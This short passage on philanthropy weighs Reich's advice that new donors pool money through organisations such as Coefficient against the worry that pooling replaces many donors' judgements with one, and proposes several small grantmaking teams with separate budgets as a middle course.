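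Reich thinks new donors want to be effective, spend their money while they live and avoid employing a large staff, and can usually manage only two of the three. He suggests giving through organisations such as Coefficient that pool donors' money. But *we need unhobbled donors* argues that pooling replaces many donors' judgements with one. Several small teams of grantmakers with separate budgets would meet both concerns, though they would duplicate some work. A grantee whose main funder withdrew would also have somewhere else to apply.
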